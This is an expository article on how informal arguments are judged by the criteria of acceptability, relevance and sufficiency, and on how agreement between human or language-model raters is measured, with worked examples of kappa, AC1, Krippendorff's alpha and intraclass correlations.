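# How reliably people and language models judge the quality of informal arguments

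## What counts as a good informal argument

An informal argument gives reasons, in ordinary language, that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Newspaper editorials, student essays, posts in online debates and much philosophy consist of such arguments. Teachers and examiners grade them, researchers have people label hundreds of them, and language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse writing) now do some of this work. A rater is the person or model that assigns the label or score. Two raters often give the same argument different marks. Measuring how often this happens, or explaining why, requires knowing what question the raters were answering.

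Blair's *Judging Arguments* gives a short example of an argument: "He'll be late for dinner. His train's been delayed." The second sentence is the premise, or stated reason, and the first is the conclusion. The inference is the step from premise to conclusion.

### Why deductive validity is the wrong test

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument with true premises is sound, and in classical logic soundness is what an arguer aims for. The train argument is not valid, because dinner may be running late too or, as Blair points out, the delay may be so long that the man misses dinner altogether. Yet it gives a good reason to a host who wants to know when to put the potatoes on. Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, set formal logic aside on the grounds that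 the vast majority of everyday arguments do not follow deductive rules.

Adding the premise "If his train has been delayed, he will be late for dinner" makes the argument valid, but the new premise is doubtful for the same reasons that the original step was uncertain. Any argument, however bad, can be made valid this way, so validity gained this way doesn't show that an argument is good. Some theorists instead add the weaker premise that the delay will probably hold him up until after dinner begins, and change the conclusion to "He'll probably be late." According to Blair, the philosopher David Hitchcock denies that any premise is missing. On Hitchcock's account, the arguer relies on a general rule that permits moving from such premises to such conclusions. If that rule were another premise, the enlarged set of premises would need a rule of its own, and so on without end.

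This dispute matters to raters because two of them can have the same doubt about an argument but record it as different flaws. A rater who adds the unstated conditional will accept the inference but doubt the conditional, while one who takes the argument as it stands will accept the premise but find that it doesn't quite support the conclusion.

An argument can also be valid and still be worthless. *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments* (Hoffmann and Catrambone, 2023) repeats an example from the literature: "Pierre and Marie Curie were both physicists, therefore Marie Curie was a physicist." Someone who doubted that Marie Curie was a physicist would learn nothing from this argument.

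### Acceptability, relevance, sufficiency

Ralph Johnson and J. Anthony Blair, two philosophers at the University of Windsor in Ontario, put a different standard into their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defense*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, many systems of informal logic have since adopted it. An argument that meets the standard is cogent, or logically good. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, define its parts as follows:

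- **Acceptability:** a premise is acceptable if it is rationally worthy of being believed.
- **Relevance:** a premise is relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion.
- **Sufficiency:** the premises are sufficient if together they give enough support to make it rational to draw the conclusion.

A slightly fuller version of the train argument meets all three criteria: "His train is running an hour late. It was due to arrive half an hour before dinner. So he will be late for dinner." Small changes to this version make it fail one criterion at a time.

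Suppose the host sees on the railway's live map that the train is running on time. The argument then fails only on acceptability, because the host is not justified in believing the first premise. Both premises are still relevant to the conclusion and would be enough to support it if they were believable.

Suppose instead that the speaker says only, "His train left four minutes late, so he will be late for dinner." The premise is true and gives the conclusion some support, but not enough. Stab and Gurevych give a comparable case from a student essay, which claims that tourism harms the natural habitats of destination countries and cites only the Great Barrier Reef as support. One reef is not enough evidence for a general claim about destination countries.

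It is harder to construct an argument that fails only on relevance. If the only premise is that the railway repainted its carriages last spring, the argument fails on both relevance and sufficiency, because it has no relevant premise to support the conclusion. For relevance alone to fail, the argument has to keep the two good premises and add the repainting as a third. The two good premises still justify the conclusion, so, as Stab and Gurevych note, an argument can violate relevance and satisfy sufficiency. Some theorists call the relevance criterion redundant because sufficiency presupposes it. Blair accepts that it does, but keeps the criterion because people do include irrelevant reasons, and a rater has to set these aside before weighing the rest.

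Johnson and Blair also matched a type of fallacy to the failure of each criterion. Hitchcock (2014), in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, calls these fallacies problematic premise, irrelevant reason, and hasty conclusion. Looking back after thirty years in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair kept the criteria only in "much-modified roles". Hoffmann and Catrambone expand the list to eight criteria, adding, for example, that the conclusion must be clearly worded and that the propositions must not contradict one another.

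### Which judgments concern a premise and which the whole set

A rater who applies the criteria to the fuller train argument makes five judgments. The rater judges whether each of the two premises is acceptable, whether each is relevant, and whether the two together are sufficient. There is only one judgment of sufficiency because it applies to the premises as a set.

Relevance fits this scheme less neatly than acceptability does. Hoffmann and Catrambone propose testing a premise's relevance by switching it from true to false and seeing whether the conclusion becomes more or less likely. Switching "It was due in half an hour before dinner" changes very little if the argument doesn't mention a delay, but a great deal if it does. Philosophers call premises that depend on each other in this way linked, as opposed to convergent premises, each of which supports the conclusion independently. A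 rater therefore has to know which premises belong together before judging whether any one of them is relevant, but has to judge relevance to find out which belong together. Hoffmann and Catrambone acknowledge this circularity and see a way out only where the arguer has already laid out the structure, as in a diagram, which seldom accompanies ordinary prose.

Theorists also disagree about whether relevance has degrees. Blair holds that a reason either bears on the conclusion or does not, and that differences of degree belong under sufficiency. Wachsmuth and colleagues' survey of the theories describes relevance as the level of support a premise provides. Two raters using these different definitions could give the four-minute delay different relevance scores even if they agreed on the facts.

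There is no general rule for how much evidence is sufficient. In Blair's examples, a single case proves that something is possible but almost nothing about most members of a class, while a well-drawn random sample of 2,000 people can support a probabilistic claim about 350 million. The wording of the conclusion matters as much as the evidence. If the premise is that his train will *probably* be an hour late, it supports "He will probably be late" but not "He will be late." Hoffmann and Catrambone call this mismatch between premise and conclusion a certainty gap, and think raters can spot it objectively because they only need to compare the qualifiers.

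### Cogency, persuasion and truth

A cogent argument may persuade nobody. A host who distrusts the railway will dismiss its announcement of a delay, and one in a bad temper may be convinced by a reason as weak as the guest's dislike of the cooking. Hoffmann and Catrambone leave persuasiveness out of their criteria because, as the philosopher Richard Feldman argued, it depends partly on how stubborn or gullible the audience is. Wachsmuth and colleagues also separate cogency from effectiveness (success in persuading the target audience) and reasonableness (an acceptable and adequate contribution to settling the issue). Each of the three heads a branch of their taxonomy of fifteen quality dimensions.

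The same distinction applies to the first criterion. *The Social Epistemology of Argument* treats acceptance as descriptive and acceptability as normative. A survey can measure how many people believe a premise, but not whether they are entitled to believe it.

A cogent argument can also have a false conclusion. If the driver makes up the lost hour and the guest arrives on time, the host will still have reasoned well. Even the premises may turn out to be false. Allen (1997), in *Should We Assess the Basic Premises of an Argument*, imagines a murder trial in which the jury hears that the accused left fingerprints on the weapon, was filmed committing the murder by a hidden camera, and confessed voluntarily. The jurors have strong reasons to believe this evidence, but all of it is false. Allen thinks that acceptability alone misses something here, since false evidence gives no real support.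 He recommends two notions of a good argument, a logical one that requires true premises and an epistemological one that requires premises the audience can reasonably accept.

Raters of informal arguments mostly work with the second notion, acceptability. Allen, following an earlier textbook, stresses that acceptability varies with what a person knows and with the date. A rater who has seen the live map and a rater who has not can disagree about the first train premise, and both can be right. If the instructions don't specify whose knowledge counts, each rater has to decide. Allen also doubts that acceptability is easier to determine than truth, as is commonly assumed, because to judge it for someone else, one must know that person's evidence and beliefs.

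### The size of the thing judged

Wachsmuth and colleagues distinguish four levels at which people assess quality: a single premise or conclusion, an argument made up of premises and a conclusion, a longer text that combines several arguments on an issue, and a debate in which such texts answer one another. Between the first two levels, a rater can also judge an inference by itself, taking the premises as given. Blair's method for this is to think of circumstances in which the premises hold but the conclusion does not, then ask how likely or plausible those circumstances are. In the fuller train argument, the host might have postponed dinner, or the guest might have caught an earlier train. If both are far-fetched, the inference is strong, whatever the live map shows. A rater who also asks whether the premises deserve belief is judging the whole argument.

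The three criteria include no rule for grading a text that contains several inferences. For example, a rater might be given this text: "The station board shows an hour's delay, so his train is running late. It was due in half an hour before dinner, so he will be late. The soufflé won't wait, so we should start without him." Each sentence contains an inference, and a rater who finds the first two strong and the third weak must still give the whole text one mark. Hoffmann and Catrambone restrict their own list to single arguments and say that assessing a combination would take more than they provide.

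The last step also differs in kind because it recommends an action. Two guests can agree that the man will be late and that the soufflé will sink, but disagree about whether that is reason enough to act, because one cares more about manners than about the soufflé. Blair holds that when such a dispute comes down to preferences, sufficiency can only mean that each side has made its best case.

A researcher can narrow the question given to raters by asking about fewer qualities or by showing less text, and can do either without the other.

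| | One criterion | Many aspects |
|---|---|---|
| **One inference or short argument** | Are the delay and the timetable enough to conclude that he will be late? | Is each premise clear, believable and relevant, and are they enough? |
| **Long text** | Does this essay give enough support for its thesis? | How good is this essay in its logic, its style and its effect on readers? |

Studies differ in both the number of qualities they assess and the amount of text they assess at once. Stab and Gurevych asked only about sufficiency, in essay paragraphs that averaged four and a half sentences. Rahimi and colleagues, whose work Wachsmuth and colleagues survey, rated entire student essays from 1 to 4 on how well the details supported the thesis, which is close to sufficiency. Hoffmann and Catrambone had two coders apply six criteria to each of 215 student arguments, counting a sub-argument for a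 premise as a separate argument. If raters agree more about the sufficiency of a paragraph than about the overall quality of an essay, we can't tell whether the number of qualities or the amount of text made the difference, because both changed.

### Agreement where there is no answer key

No method can settle whether an hour's delay is enough in the way a proof can settle whether an argument is deductively valid. Blair expects reasonable people to differ over both whether an argument meets a criterion and how strict the standard should be. Researchers therefore compare raters with one another, usually with a coefficient that corrects for chance agreement. This measures reliability, which is whether another rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same score. Validity in testing, which is unrelated to deductive validity, is whether the scores reflect the quality they are supposed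 to measure.

Unreliable ratings leave little to interpret. If two raters with the same information and instructions give one argument opposite labels, at least one label does not reflect the argument's sufficiency. But high reliability does not establish validity. Hoffmann and Catrambone define an "objective" criterion as one that educated people apply in the same way and continue to do so over time. After substantial training, their two coders reached reliabilities between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would be perfect. That is good evidence that two people can learn to use one rubric alike, but agreement between the coders cannot show whether the rubric identifies bad arguments.

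Stab and Gurevych found errors that raters could easily share. One essay claimed that watching too much television *can* harm communication abilities, and offered a single example about children who prefer cartoons to meeting their classmates. One example is enough because the claim says "can", but annotators tended to overlook such words and hastily marked the arguments insufficient. The researchers noticed because the three annotators did not all make this mistake on the same items. Length had a similar effect. One annotator marked remarkably few arguments as insufficient, and the arguments in question had many premises, which suggested to Stab and Gurevych that people are more likely to perceive a longer argument as sufficient. If all three annotators had shared either tendency, they would have agreed more often, but on wrong labels.

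## How agreement between raters is measured

Suppose two raters read the same 100 arguments and mark each one sufficient or insufficient. The simplest measure of their agreement is raw agreement, the share of arguments that both label the same way. If they match on 90 arguments, raw agreement is 90%. Some of those matches would occur even if neither rater read the arguments, because two people who label by tossing a coin will agree about half the time.

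### Kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that corrects for these lucky matches:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the amount by which the raters' agreement exceeds chance, divided by the most it could have exceeded chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below chance. To calculate chance agreement, the share of items the first rater gave each label is multiplied by the share the second rater gave that label, and the products are added.

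If each rater marks 50 of the 100 arguments sufficient, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. With 90% raw agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Now suppose that the arguments are better and each rater marks 90 of the 100 sufficient, but the raters still agree on 90 arguments. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa almost halves, to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

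Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, or the prevalence effect. It looks less paradoxical in the counts. In the second case, both raters say "sufficient" 85 times and "insufficient" 5 times, and they disagree on the other 10, with each rater calling five of those insufficient. Each rater therefore labels ten arguments insufficient, and the other agrees on only five of them. In the first case, if the disagreements are again evenly divided, each rater labels 50 arguments insufficient and the other agrees on 45. Someone who wants the raters to pick out weak arguments has good reason to trust the second pair less. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, describe an earlier proposal to report agreement separately for each label. For the second pair, that gives 94% for "sufficient" and 50% for "insufficient", which is more informative than either the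 overall agreement of 90% or the kappa of 0.44.

The lower kappa is also less certain, because it depends heavily on a few insufficient arguments. The usual rough formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.92 in the balanced case and about 0.12 to 0.77 in the lopsided one. James (2026) calls reporting such intervals essential in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research.

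Kappa's second oddity, which is harder to defend, is that it can be higher when raters differ in how strict they are. Suppose two raters agree on 60 arguments out of 100. If both mark 60 sufficient, kappa is 0.17. If one marks 60 sufficient and the other only 30, kappa rises to 0.26. Raters with different habits would match less often by chance, so the same number of matches gives a higher kappa.

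### Gwet's coefficients

The statistician Kilem Gwet kept the form of Cohen's equation but changed the estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, his coefficient AC1 uses 2 × q × (1 − q), where q is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged across the two raters. This estimate shrinks as the split between labels becomes more uneven, whereas Cohen's grows. In the table, raw agreement is always 90%, and the two raters use "sufficient" as often as each other.

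| Arguments each rater marks sufficient | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends switching from kappa to AC1 once one label covers more than about 60% of cases. That paper holds the raters' accuracy fixed. The table holds raw agreement fixed instead, and kappa barely changes until the label's share reaches about 80%.

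The case for AC1 is that raters may call most arguments sufficient because most of them are, so it seems wrong to attribute their agreement to luck. But AC1 can also be high for raters who don't distinguish sufficient arguments from insufficient ones at all. If two people each mark 90% of arguments sufficient at random, without reading them, they will agree about 82% of the time. Their kappa is 0, as it should be, but their AC1 is 0.78.

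The two kinds of coefficient can also differ widely on real data. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators rated evidence and written justifications for correctness, coherence and completeness. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, averaged 0.157 on these ratings, while AC2, Gwet's version for ordered scores, averaged 0.764. The paper attributes the gap to scores bunched in a narrow range rather than to serious disagreement. That is plausible, since two raters who give nearly everything a 4 or a 5 will rarely differ by much. But an alpha of 0.157 still means that one annotator's scores poorly predict which items the other would rank higher.

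### More raters, and scores instead of labels

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, and Fleiss' kappa handles three or more by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If two of three raters call an argument sufficient and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the observed agreement for that argument is 1/3. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for every argument. It also treats the raters as interchangeable, because it pools their labels to estimate chance agreement.

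Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even when some of them skip some arguments. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from 1 to 3, the usual squared distance counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 four times as much as one between 1 and 2, while plain kappa counts them equally. Cohen later added a weighted kappa that gives similar partial credit for two raters. With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is roughly equivalent to Cohen's kappa only when both raters use each label equally often, though James describes the two as equivalent without this condition. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) points out that alpha pools the raters' labels, while Cohen's kappa keeps each rater's shares separate.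 For the two raters who marked 60 and 30 arguments sufficient, kappa is 0.26 and alpha is 0.20.

When raters give scores, researchers often report a plain correlation, usually Pearson's. It measures whether one rater's scores rise in step with another's, and it is not affected by any constant difference between them. If rater A gives four arguments 2, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the raters never give the same argument the same score.

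| Measure for A and B | Value |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distance | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.77 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 |

All of these values are correct. If the scores decide who wins an essay prize, B's strictness does no harm, because both raters would rank the essays the same way. But if a score of 2 is a fail, whether an essay passes can depend on which rater marks it.

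The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. It has two main forms. The absolute-agreement form counts differences in strictness between raters as error, and the consistency form ignores them. Unlike Pearson's correlation, even the consistency form is lower when one rater spreads scores more widely than another. For example, scores of 1, 3 and 5 correlate perfectly with scores of 2, 3 and 4, but their intraclass correlation for consistency is 0.80.

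Borowiec and Castle (2019), in *Using Rater Cognition to Improve Generalizability of an Assessment of Scientific Argumentation*, report both absolute agreement and consistency. Four graduate students scored schoolchildren's written arguments about questions such as whether a block of clay changes volume when rolled into a ball. On one question, with a revised scoring guide, absolute agreement was 0.283 and consistency was 0.403. Differences in the raters' strictness account for the gap, but both figures are low. Across all the questions, lasting differences between the children explained only 19% of the variation in scores under the revised guide and 15% under the original.

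### What averaging does

One way round unreliable raters is to hire more of them and average their scores. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of k raters:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The formula follows from treating each score as a judgment of the argument that all raters share plus a deviation specific to the rater. If the shared part has a variance of 1 and the deviation a variance of 2, a single rater's reliability is 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33. If the deviations are independent, averaging the scores of k raters divides the variance of the deviations by k, so reliability rises to 1 / (1 + 2/3) = 0.60 with three raters and 1 / (1 + 2/10) = 0.83 with ten.

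Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this on a standard set of 353 word pairs that people score from 1 to 10 for similarity in meaning. They collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair and compared the sets. Reliability was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using only two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability rose across the whole range as more ratings were averaged. It applies to averages of scores, though, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on labels.

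The figure of 0.83 for ten raters means that another ten, recruited in the same way, would produce similar averages. The ten can still disagree with each other, since the reliability of a single rater stays at 0.33 however many are added. Suppose half of all raters give arguments from analogy a 1 on principle and the other half give them a 5. Any large panel will reliably give such an argument an average of about 3, although no rater thinks it deserves a 3. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. If everyone tends to find longer arguments sufficient, the formula counts that tendency as part of the shared judgment.

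Researchers sometimes mistake the reliability of an average rating for agreement between raters. *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion* (2022) reports intraclass correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 for averaged ratings of group cohesion and concludes that the raters agreed to a high degree. But high reliability in an average doesn't imply close agreement. In the word-pair data, the average had a reliability of 0.940 while individual raters had 0.574. Wong and Paritosh advise reporting both figures, as *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) does for three experts in a safety test of mental-health AI. Single-rater reliability was below 0.40 on every factor, and averaging the three experts' ratings raised it only to between 0.223 and 0.556. The paper attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks. If that is right, a larger panel would make the average more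 reliable but would not make the experts agree more.

### Reporting choices that move the figure

Researchers can change an agreement figure considerably without changing any ratings, most easily by choosing which raters to compare. Seven raters form 21 pairs and 35 trios, and some of these will agree better than others, partly by luck. Wachsmuth and colleagues gave alpha for their expert corpus only for the pair that agreed most. In their earlier pilot study, agreement among all seven raters was at most 0.22 on any quality, while agreement among the three who agreed most on each quality ranged from 0.23 to 0.60. These trios were picked after the ratings were made, and the best trio could differ from one quality to another. The higher figures therefore show that some people can agree on the task, but they are poor predictors of how well three new raters would agree.

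Dropping inconsistent raters has a similar effect. If A and B agree on 80% of arguments and each agrees with C on 60%, the average over the three pairs is 67%, and removing C raises it to 80%. Removing C is legitimate if C failed a check unrelated to the disputed arguments, such as a question with an obvious answer. It is not legitimate to remove C for disagreeing with A and B, because the rise in agreement then follows from the exclusion rule, and C may be the only one who read the arguments carefully.

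A researcher can also merge points on the scale. Borowiec and Castle, for example, combined the two lowest of the four scores in their old scoring guide to compare it with their new one, which used a single score for both. Merging never lowers raw agreement, but it can raise or lower kappa. Suppose two raters sort 100 arguments into weak, middling and strong. They agree on 45 weak, 40 middling and 5 strong arguments. They disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of them middling and the other five strong. Kappa is 0.83. Merging middling with strong removes every disagreement and raises kappa to 1. Merging weak with middling leaves all ten disagreements and lowers kappa to 0.44, because each rater now puts 90 of the 100 arguments in the same category. Combining several judgments into one verdict can change agreement in much the same way.

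Measured agreement depends on the choice of arguments as much as on the choice of raters. An intraclass correlation compares differences between items with the noise in the ratings, so it falls when the items are all of similar quality. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the quality of the arguments has a variance of 2, reliability is 2 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. If the variance in quality is only 0.5 and the same raters judge just as carefully, reliability is 0.33. *When zero may not be zero* makes this point about grant review, where an earlier study had found zero reliability among reviewers of top-quality proposals. The paper uses data on a complete range of submissions to the National Institutes of Health and the American Institute of Biological Sciences to show that estimates from such a narrow range of quality are likely to be zero in many scenarios. A researcher who mixes excellent arguments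 with very bad ones will get a high coefficient, but it is weak evidence of how reliably the same raters would judge a set of decent student essays.

Agreement values also depend on when a researcher averages the scores. In *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026) had a teacher, fellow students and six language models score 35 student texts on six qualities. They report these AC2 values for agreement with the teacher: 0.33 for five of the models, 0.17 for the sixth, and 1 for the first set of student reviews. The values appear to compare raters' average scores on the six qualities rather than their scores on each of the 35 texts. Rounding each rater's average on each quality to a whole number, and counting how many of the six match the teacher's, reproduces every value except the 0.17. If so, the 1 means only that the students'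 averages round to the same numbers as the teacher's. On one text whose scores the paper prints, the teacher gave 5, 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, while the first student gave 4 on all six qualities.

### "Fair", "moderate", "substantial"

Researchers commonly describe a coefficient with a word, usually taken from a scale in a 1977 article by the statisticians J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch. Landis and Koch called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They described these divisions as arbitrary.

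Other writers use different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats values above 0.6 as acceptable and above 0.8 as strong. For intraclass correlations, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* calls anything under 0.40 poor and requires 0.60 for "good". James reports that medical and psychometric researchers often require more than 0.75 before calling reliability strong. A single-rater figure of 0.33 is therefore "fair" on one scale and "poor" on another.

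The label used to describe agreement also depends on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder reached a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same patients, so their agreement was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* concludes that researchers should not apply the Landis and Koch labels to AC1.

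Wong and colleagues object to any fixed cut-off for subjective tasks. Raters judging whether online comments are toxic typically reach agreement values of 0.2 to 0.4, and in one large study of emotions in faces more than 80% of the values were below 0.6. Wong and colleagues propose having a second group rate the same items and using the agreement within and between the groups as the standard. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* takes the simpler view that how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. A kappa of 0.5 may be far too low for deciding whether to fail one student, but adequate for finding out whether a course improved the arguments of 500 students on average.

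## Rating an argument on separate dimensions

A single quality score doesn't show which part of the judgment two raters disagree about. Wachsmuth and colleagues had the same three people score the same texts on fifteen dimensions, so their agreement about sufficiency, for example, can be compared with their agreement about clarity.

### The fifteen dimensions

Wachsmuth and colleagues drew their list of dimensions from theories of argument going back to Aristotle. It has three main dimensions: cogency (logic), effectiveness (persuasion) and reasonableness (helping to settle the issue). Under these are eleven finer dimensions, and the list also includes a score for overall quality. They left out "strength" because theorists use the word both for arguments that persuade an audience and for arguments that ought to.

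Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency each have a local and a global version. The local versions are the three criteria of cogency, while the global versions concern the wider debate. Suppose a debater cites good surveys to show that most people find plastic water bottles ugly. The surveys are locally sufficient for that conclusion, but the argument has little global relevance because it hardly helps to settle whether to ban the bottles. It also lacks global sufficiency if the debater ignores the obvious objections to a ban.

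Wachsmuth and colleagues expect a cogent argument to have an advantage both in persuading people and in resolving an issue, so under their theory, scores on the different branches should correlate to some extent.

### Three experts and 304 arguments

The texts came from debate portals, websites where users post arguments for or against a motion. For each side of 16 issues, Wachsmuth and colleagues took the five most convincing posts according to an earlier crowdsourced ranking, and five more from different levels of that ranking. The resulting 320 posts included both strong and weak arguments, and such a mixture tends to raise agreement coefficients.

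Seven of the researchers had first tried the scheme in the pilot study, scoring 20 online comments with simple guidelines based on the definitions. Alpha never exceeded 0.22. After discussing the results, they rewrote the guidelines and cut the scale from four points to three because hardly anyone had used the lowest and highest scores. Three of them then scored the corpus, Dagstuhl-15512, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). All three considered 304 of its 320 posts to be arguments.

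The table shows alpha for the two experts who agreed most and the share of the 304 arguments that all three experts scored the same.

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Alpha, best pair | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cogency** | Are the premises acceptable, relevant and sufficient? | 0.44 | 40% |
| Local acceptability | Do the premises deserve belief? | 0.46 | 27% |
| Local relevance | Do they bear on the conclusion? | 0.47 | 33% |
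| Local sufficiency | Do they together give enough reason for it? | 0.44 | 37% |
| **Effectiveness** | Does the argument persuade its audience? | 0.45 | 42% |
| Credibility | Does the author seem worth believing? | 0.37 | 38% |
| Emotional appeal | Do the emotions it creates make the audience more open to it? | 0.26 | 43% |
| Clarity | Is the language correct, unambiguous and to the point? | 0.35 | 29% |
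| Appropriateness | Does the language suit the issue? | 0.36 | 17% |
| Arrangement | Do the parts come in the right order? | 0.39 | 27% |
| **Reasonableness** | Does it help resolve the issue in an acceptable way? | 0.50 | 41% |
| Global acceptability | Would the audience accept the use of this argument? | 0.44 | 32% |
| Global relevance | Does it help people reach a conclusion on the issue? | 0.42 | 22% |
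| Global sufficiency | Does it answer foreseeable counterarguments? | 0.27 | 45% |
| **Overall quality** | How good is the argument in total? | 0.51 | 44% |

The experts agreed most about overall quality (0.51), though only slightly more than about the logical dimensions (0.44 to 0.47). They agreed less about most matters of style and feeling. Wachsmuth and colleagues suggest that the detailed scheme may have guided the overall score well. Another possible reason is that an overall score combines many judgments, so a rater who is harsh on one aspect and generous on another ends up near the middle.

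Every row of the table reports agreement between the two experts who agreed most, which makes agreement look higher than it was among all three. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) calculated alpha for all three experts together and found 0.37 for cogency, 0.31 for effectiveness, and 0.44 for both reasonableness and overall quality.

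The last column also needs careful reading. The experts agreed fully on about 45% of posts for global sufficiency and 44% for overall quality, but alpha is 0.27 for global sufficiency and 0.51 for overall quality. Few posts rebut any counterargument, so the majority score for global sufficiency was 1 on 231 of the 304 posts. If each expert had used the three scores in the same proportions as the majority scores, chance alone would have produced full agreement on about 45% of posts for global sufficiency, but only 20% for overall quality. Both estimates are probably too high, because majority scores are usually more concentrated than individual ones, but the difference between them is large.

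For the same reason, a majority among three raters is weak evidence of agreement. Wachsmuth and colleagues argue that the corpus is suitable for testing automatic assessment partly because at least two of the three experts agreed on 87.5% to 98% of posts, depending on the dimension. But with three raters and three possible scores, at least two will very often match by chance. The same rough calculation puts chance agreement at about 90% for cogency, and the actual figure was 91.8%.

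### Two posts about plastic bottles

Wachsmuth and colleagues print every score for two posts on whether to ban plastic water bottles. The one in favour of a ban argues that the bottles pollute the land, hold only filtered tap water and enrich big companies, and it would allow them only in emergencies such as Hurricane Katrina. These are some of the scores it received from the three experts, A, B and C:

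| | Acceptability | Relevance | Sufficiency | Cogency | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

B is the strictest of the three, with an average score of 1.9, compared with 2.9 for A and 2.6 for C. Of the 15 dimensions, B scores the post lower than A on 13 and lower than C on 10, and never scores it higher than either.

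All three raters agree only on local relevance and local sufficiency. They disagree about cogency, which is defined in terms of acceptability, relevance and sufficiency. A and C both scored those three criteria 3, 3 and 2, but A scored cogency 3 and C scored it 2. C's score is consistent with taking the lowest of the three scores, and A's with rounding their average. The definition allows either method, so raters can agree on all three criteria and still score cogency differently.

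The post against the ban argues that it would hurt the economy, that compostable bottles are coming onto the market, and that bottled water has a better safety record than tap water. It is the only post in the corpus with a majority score of 3 for global sufficiency. B's average is again the lowest, at 2.5 compared with 2.9 and 2.8 for the other two experts, but B scores the post higher than C does for credibility and emotional appeal, and all three experts give it a 3 overall. B's strictness depends on the text and the dimension, so adding a fixed amount to all of B's scores would not remove it.

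Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, measured how far each of three experts' scores differed from the majority score over the whole corpus. On overall quality, the average differences were 0.27, 0.26 and 0.14 points. The third expert is not necessarily the best judge, because an expert who is stricter than one colleague and more lenient than the other will tend to be closest to the majority. On appropriateness, where the three agreed least often, one expert differed from the majority by 0.46 points and the others by 0.30 and 0.26. *Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (2023) later split this dimension into finer flaws. Its ratings of inappropriateness had a rank correlation of 0.41 with the experts' appropriateness scores, so a different scheme partly reproduced their ordering of the texts.

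Wachsmuth and Werner also found that length predicted the scores. Always guessing the average sufficiency score gave a mean error of 0.39 points. A program that used only measures of length, such as the number of words and sentences, reduced the error to 0.30, and adding seven other types of feature did not reduce it further. Longer posts may offer more support. But Stab and Gurevych suspected that length itself influenced their own raters, who gave only yes-or-no judgments of sufficiency. If it also influenced the experts here, some of the agreement in the corpus is due to length rather than sufficiency.

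### Whether raters separate the dimensions

Each expert's cogency scores correlated with their own sufficiency scores at 0.84, averaged over the three experts. The correlation with cogency was 0.64 for local acceptability and 0.61 for local relevance. The 0.84 correlation is high enough that the experts' cogency and sufficiency scores may reflect a single judgment.

Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. An argument cannot be fully cogent without sufficient premises, and these posts usually fall short on sufficiency. The majority score for sufficiency was 1 on 172 posts, compared with 84 for acceptability and 25 for relevance. If cogency depends on the weakest criterion, it will follow sufficiency closely even when a rater judges each criterion carefully. The experts did not apply that rule strictly, however. The majority score was 3 on 23 posts for cogency and on only 13 for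 sufficiency, so at least ten posts got full marks for cogency but not for sufficiency.

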